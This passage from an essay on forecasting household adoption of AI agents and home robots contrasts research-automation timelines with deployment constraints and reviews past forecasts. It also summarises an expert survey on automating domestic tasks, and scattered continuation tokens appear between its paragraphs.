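Neither definition includes household use, and it isn't one of the main inputs. The forecasters extrapolate how much AI speeds up employees' work, what share of Anthropic's research tasks it has automated and how good its research judgement has become. All three can rise even if most families have never tried an agent.

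Most of the constraints on a household also don't apply to a laboratory. It has staff to install and maintain the model, its engineers can test much of the code automatically, and nobody has to persuade a partner or a nanny. The laboratory also gains much more than a household that saves an hour on groceries. So AI could be doing most AI research in 2028 while people in the same city still load the dishwasher by hand.

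Households could affect AI research indirectly, because their subscriptions add to AI companies' revenue. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, considered companies' revenue as one of two new ways to forecast when AI would automate coding, though they preferred to use the speed-up that engineers get from AI. If households stopped paying, investors might become less willing to cover AI companies' losses, and the companies would have less to spend on computing. For now, though, investors and business customers can keep research going without money from most families.

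Forecasts of AI capability have changed this year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues thought 2027 likely. The group's earlier forecasts had been too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. A capability date is therefore quite likely to be off by a year or two, but for homes that error is small compared with the nine years between the two delivery routes.

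Faster research makes the household constraints more important to a forecast. If AI could do every part of running a home by 2028, any delay after that would be due entirely to deployment.

The disagreement between the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore narrower for homes than for AI in general. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving fast, and they say the world in 2027 will look much like it did in 2025. They disagree with the AI Futures Project about whether AI that improves itself would become powerful enough to remove the external limits. They concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. As of July, Narayanan (2026) still defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, but only "unless and until" such a break occurs.

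### When progress itself needs homes

One argument suggests that the date when AI reaches a given capability could depend on its use in homes. Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero, which took three hours to become better at chess than any human, with Waymo, whose self-driving cars have taken about two decades to develop. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and the rules of chess determined at once whether it had won. Waymo had to send cars onto real streets, find out what went wrong and try again. Narayanan and Kapoor think most useful tasks resemble driving more than chess. If they are right, each round of improvement has to wait until people have used the previous version widely.

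Household tasks fall on both sides of this line. A company can build thousands of imitation shopping websites and check automatically whether an agent bought the right nappies at the right price. It can't easily simulate what a toddler does to a pile of folded laundry, or how a wet glass slips. Families' preferences are also hard to learn in a laboratory. Newman quotes the observation that organisations rarely write down how they do things, and families are even less likely to write down details such as which jumpers can't go in the dryer.

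Slow adoption of robots could delay the capability date itself, as well as everything after it. Suppose a robot needs a million hours of experience in varied homes before it is good enough for ordinary buyers. If 1,000 robots each work four hours a day, they collect that much in about eight months. If only 100 households will accept an unfinished robot, it takes almost seven years. Simply adding one year and 12 years to 2027 would then give dates that are too early.

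Companies can get around the trap because they need data from fewer than one in a hundred homes. Several already pay people to film their housework, sell cleaning visits below cost or guide early robots remotely. In *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues on a 2016 Stanford panel expected another remedy, in which robots would pool data from many homes and machine learning would use it to improve robots already in service.

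Some who expect rapid progress also suggest, Newman writes, that an AI good enough to exceed all human programmers would have developed general skills, and so would need much less feedback to learn other work. Those skills could well help a robot plan a kitchen clean, but they seem less likely to help it judge how hard to grip a particular family's chipped mugs. The AI Futures Project also describes its top-expert milestone as the automation of white-collar work, so robots with hands may need a separate timeline.

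### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *A Robot in Every Home*, Bill Gates (2007) compared the robot industry with the computer industry of the mid-1970s. He imagined an office worker using a desktop PC to monitor household robots that cleaned the floors, folded the laundry, guarded the house and helped care for a bedridden mother.

Gates wrote that nobody could be certain when the robot industry would take off, "or even if". He also expected most robots to be specialised machines that looked nothing like people. He has been right so far, since only robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers have sold in large numbers. People mostly control them from a phone instead of a desktop PC.

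The forecasts in his article that gave dates came from other people, and they were too optimistic. South Korea's information ministry hoped to have a robot in every home there by 2013. Three years after that deadline, iRobot had sold 16 million Roombas worldwide, according to *Vacuum Cleaners (Annotated)* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). That is fewer than the number of households in South Korea. Other companies sold robot vacuums too, but not nearly enough to make the forecast correct. The Japanese Robot Association predicted that personal robots would be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025. Rivière and Denain put cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion in early 2026. The forecast also covered other kinds of personal robot, but those have sold much less.

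Stone and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the many new uses people had expected for home robots "have not materialized". They blamed stairs and single steps, hardware that was hard to build, and a shortage of applications that people wanted enough to buy. Only the shortage of applications was a problem of demand, and better AI alone would not have solved it.

The panel behind the report from AI100, a Stanford project, forecast in the companion page on 2030 that research on robot arms would eventually be useful in the home, "perhaps around 2025". That was a good estimate for a first product, since 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025. According to AI100's summary, the panel also expected personal robots to be among the physical AI in a typical North American city in 2030. A few hundred humanoids in a large city might satisfy that wording, and so might robot vacuums, so the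 forecast will be hard to prove wrong.

Smart homes also spread slowly. In 2001, Edwards and Grinter avoided this kind of error by predicting what would go wrong without giving a date.

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, also fits. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but judge that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong about the direction of change. They report that he has conceded this.

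The handful of well-known forecasts were more accurate about what the technology would do than about how many people would have it. They are not a fair sample, because people remember the striking failures. Still, a forecaster who is right about AI capability in 2027 deserves less trust on what homes will look like in 2030 than on what AI will be able to do.

### Experts on housework

The most detailed forecast of household automation is by Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023). They asked 65 AI experts, 29 in the UK and 36 in Japan, how much of the time people spend on each of 17 domestic tasks could be automated in five and in ten years. The experts answered alone, then saw a summary of the group's answers, with written explanations for the highest and lowest ones, and could revise their own. All but eight changed at least one answer.

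On average they thought that 27% of the time spent on a task could be automated within five years, and 39% within ten.

| Task | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

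These percentages apply only to the first of the three questions. The researchers told the experts to consider whether automation was technically feasible, not whether families would want it. If 39% of the time spent on a task can be automated but one home in ten uses the automation, the average time saved across all homes is about 4%.

The experts found the instruction hard to follow. Most of their explanations for low scores on care work were about whether parents would accept a machine, how it would affect the child and who would see the data. One wrote that almost any manual task could be automated in a suitably designed environment, and that cost was the real bottleneck. The figures therefore mix forecasts of capability with guesses about adoption, in unknown proportions.

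The forecasts also depend heavily on who answered. The most pessimistic expert's ten-year average was 9% and the most optimistic expert's was 72%. British men averaged 46%, Japanese men 35%, and women in both countries about 38%. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in senior jobs have done little housework and may see little demand for automating it. People in research and development, who presumably knew most about building the machines, gave 35%, compared with 42% for people in business.

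The experts answered between September 2020 and June 2021, so the five years their estimates covered have now passed. Nobody has measured the outcome, but the estimate for grocery shopping looks about right or slightly early, since agents can now place an order but a person still has to check the basket. The estimate for dishes looks too high given what robots can do in kitchens, unless it counts the ordinary dishwasher, and cooking looks even further off. The experts' ranking, with shopping the easiest to automate and looking after small children the hardest, holds up better than their percentages.

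### Dated forecasts of household use

Few current forecasters predict when households will use AI assistants, and fewer define what counts as household use. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that younger people following AI today will see powerful AI go from effectively 0% to more than 90% "full adoption" in their lifetime. He means AI that businesses have built deeply into their work and that acts as a personal assistant, rather than chatbots. He describes the present as the first half-decade of a 50-year process and calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". Crawford guesses that the transition will take decades.

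| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Whose use counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would choose AI over the best human researchers | Likely 2027 | Nobody's |
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues | 39% of the time spent on an average domestic task could be automated | 2030–31 | Nobody's |
| Epoch AI | A product launched in 2022 reaches half of homes, if it follows the historical trend | About 2034 | American households that have the product |
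| Interconnects | Powerful AI reaches over 90% "full adoption" | Within the lifetime of today's younger people | Not defined |
| Roots of Progress | The economy and society complete the transition to AI | Decades | Not defined |

Only Epoch AI's extrapolation specifies a share of households, and chatbot adoption has already outpaced it. Lambert's forecast could be consistent with almost every home using an agent by 2035 or not until 2070. He also expects an average American's home and appliances to look much the same in 50 years, which is hard to reconcile with most kitchens having a robot.

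Forecasters could make their forecasts easier to check by predicting, for example, the year when half of American households will have an agent complete at least one household task every week. For shopping, capable agents and popular products already exist, so only the spread of use remains uncertain. If that takes three years from Muse's launch in September 2026, the year would be 2029, and if it takes 12 years, it would be 2038.

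How soon 10% of households delegate a weekly chore to an agent will be an early clue. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10%. If agents get there by the autumn of 2028, they will be spreading as fast as chatbots did, and a forecast of 2038 will start to look much too late.
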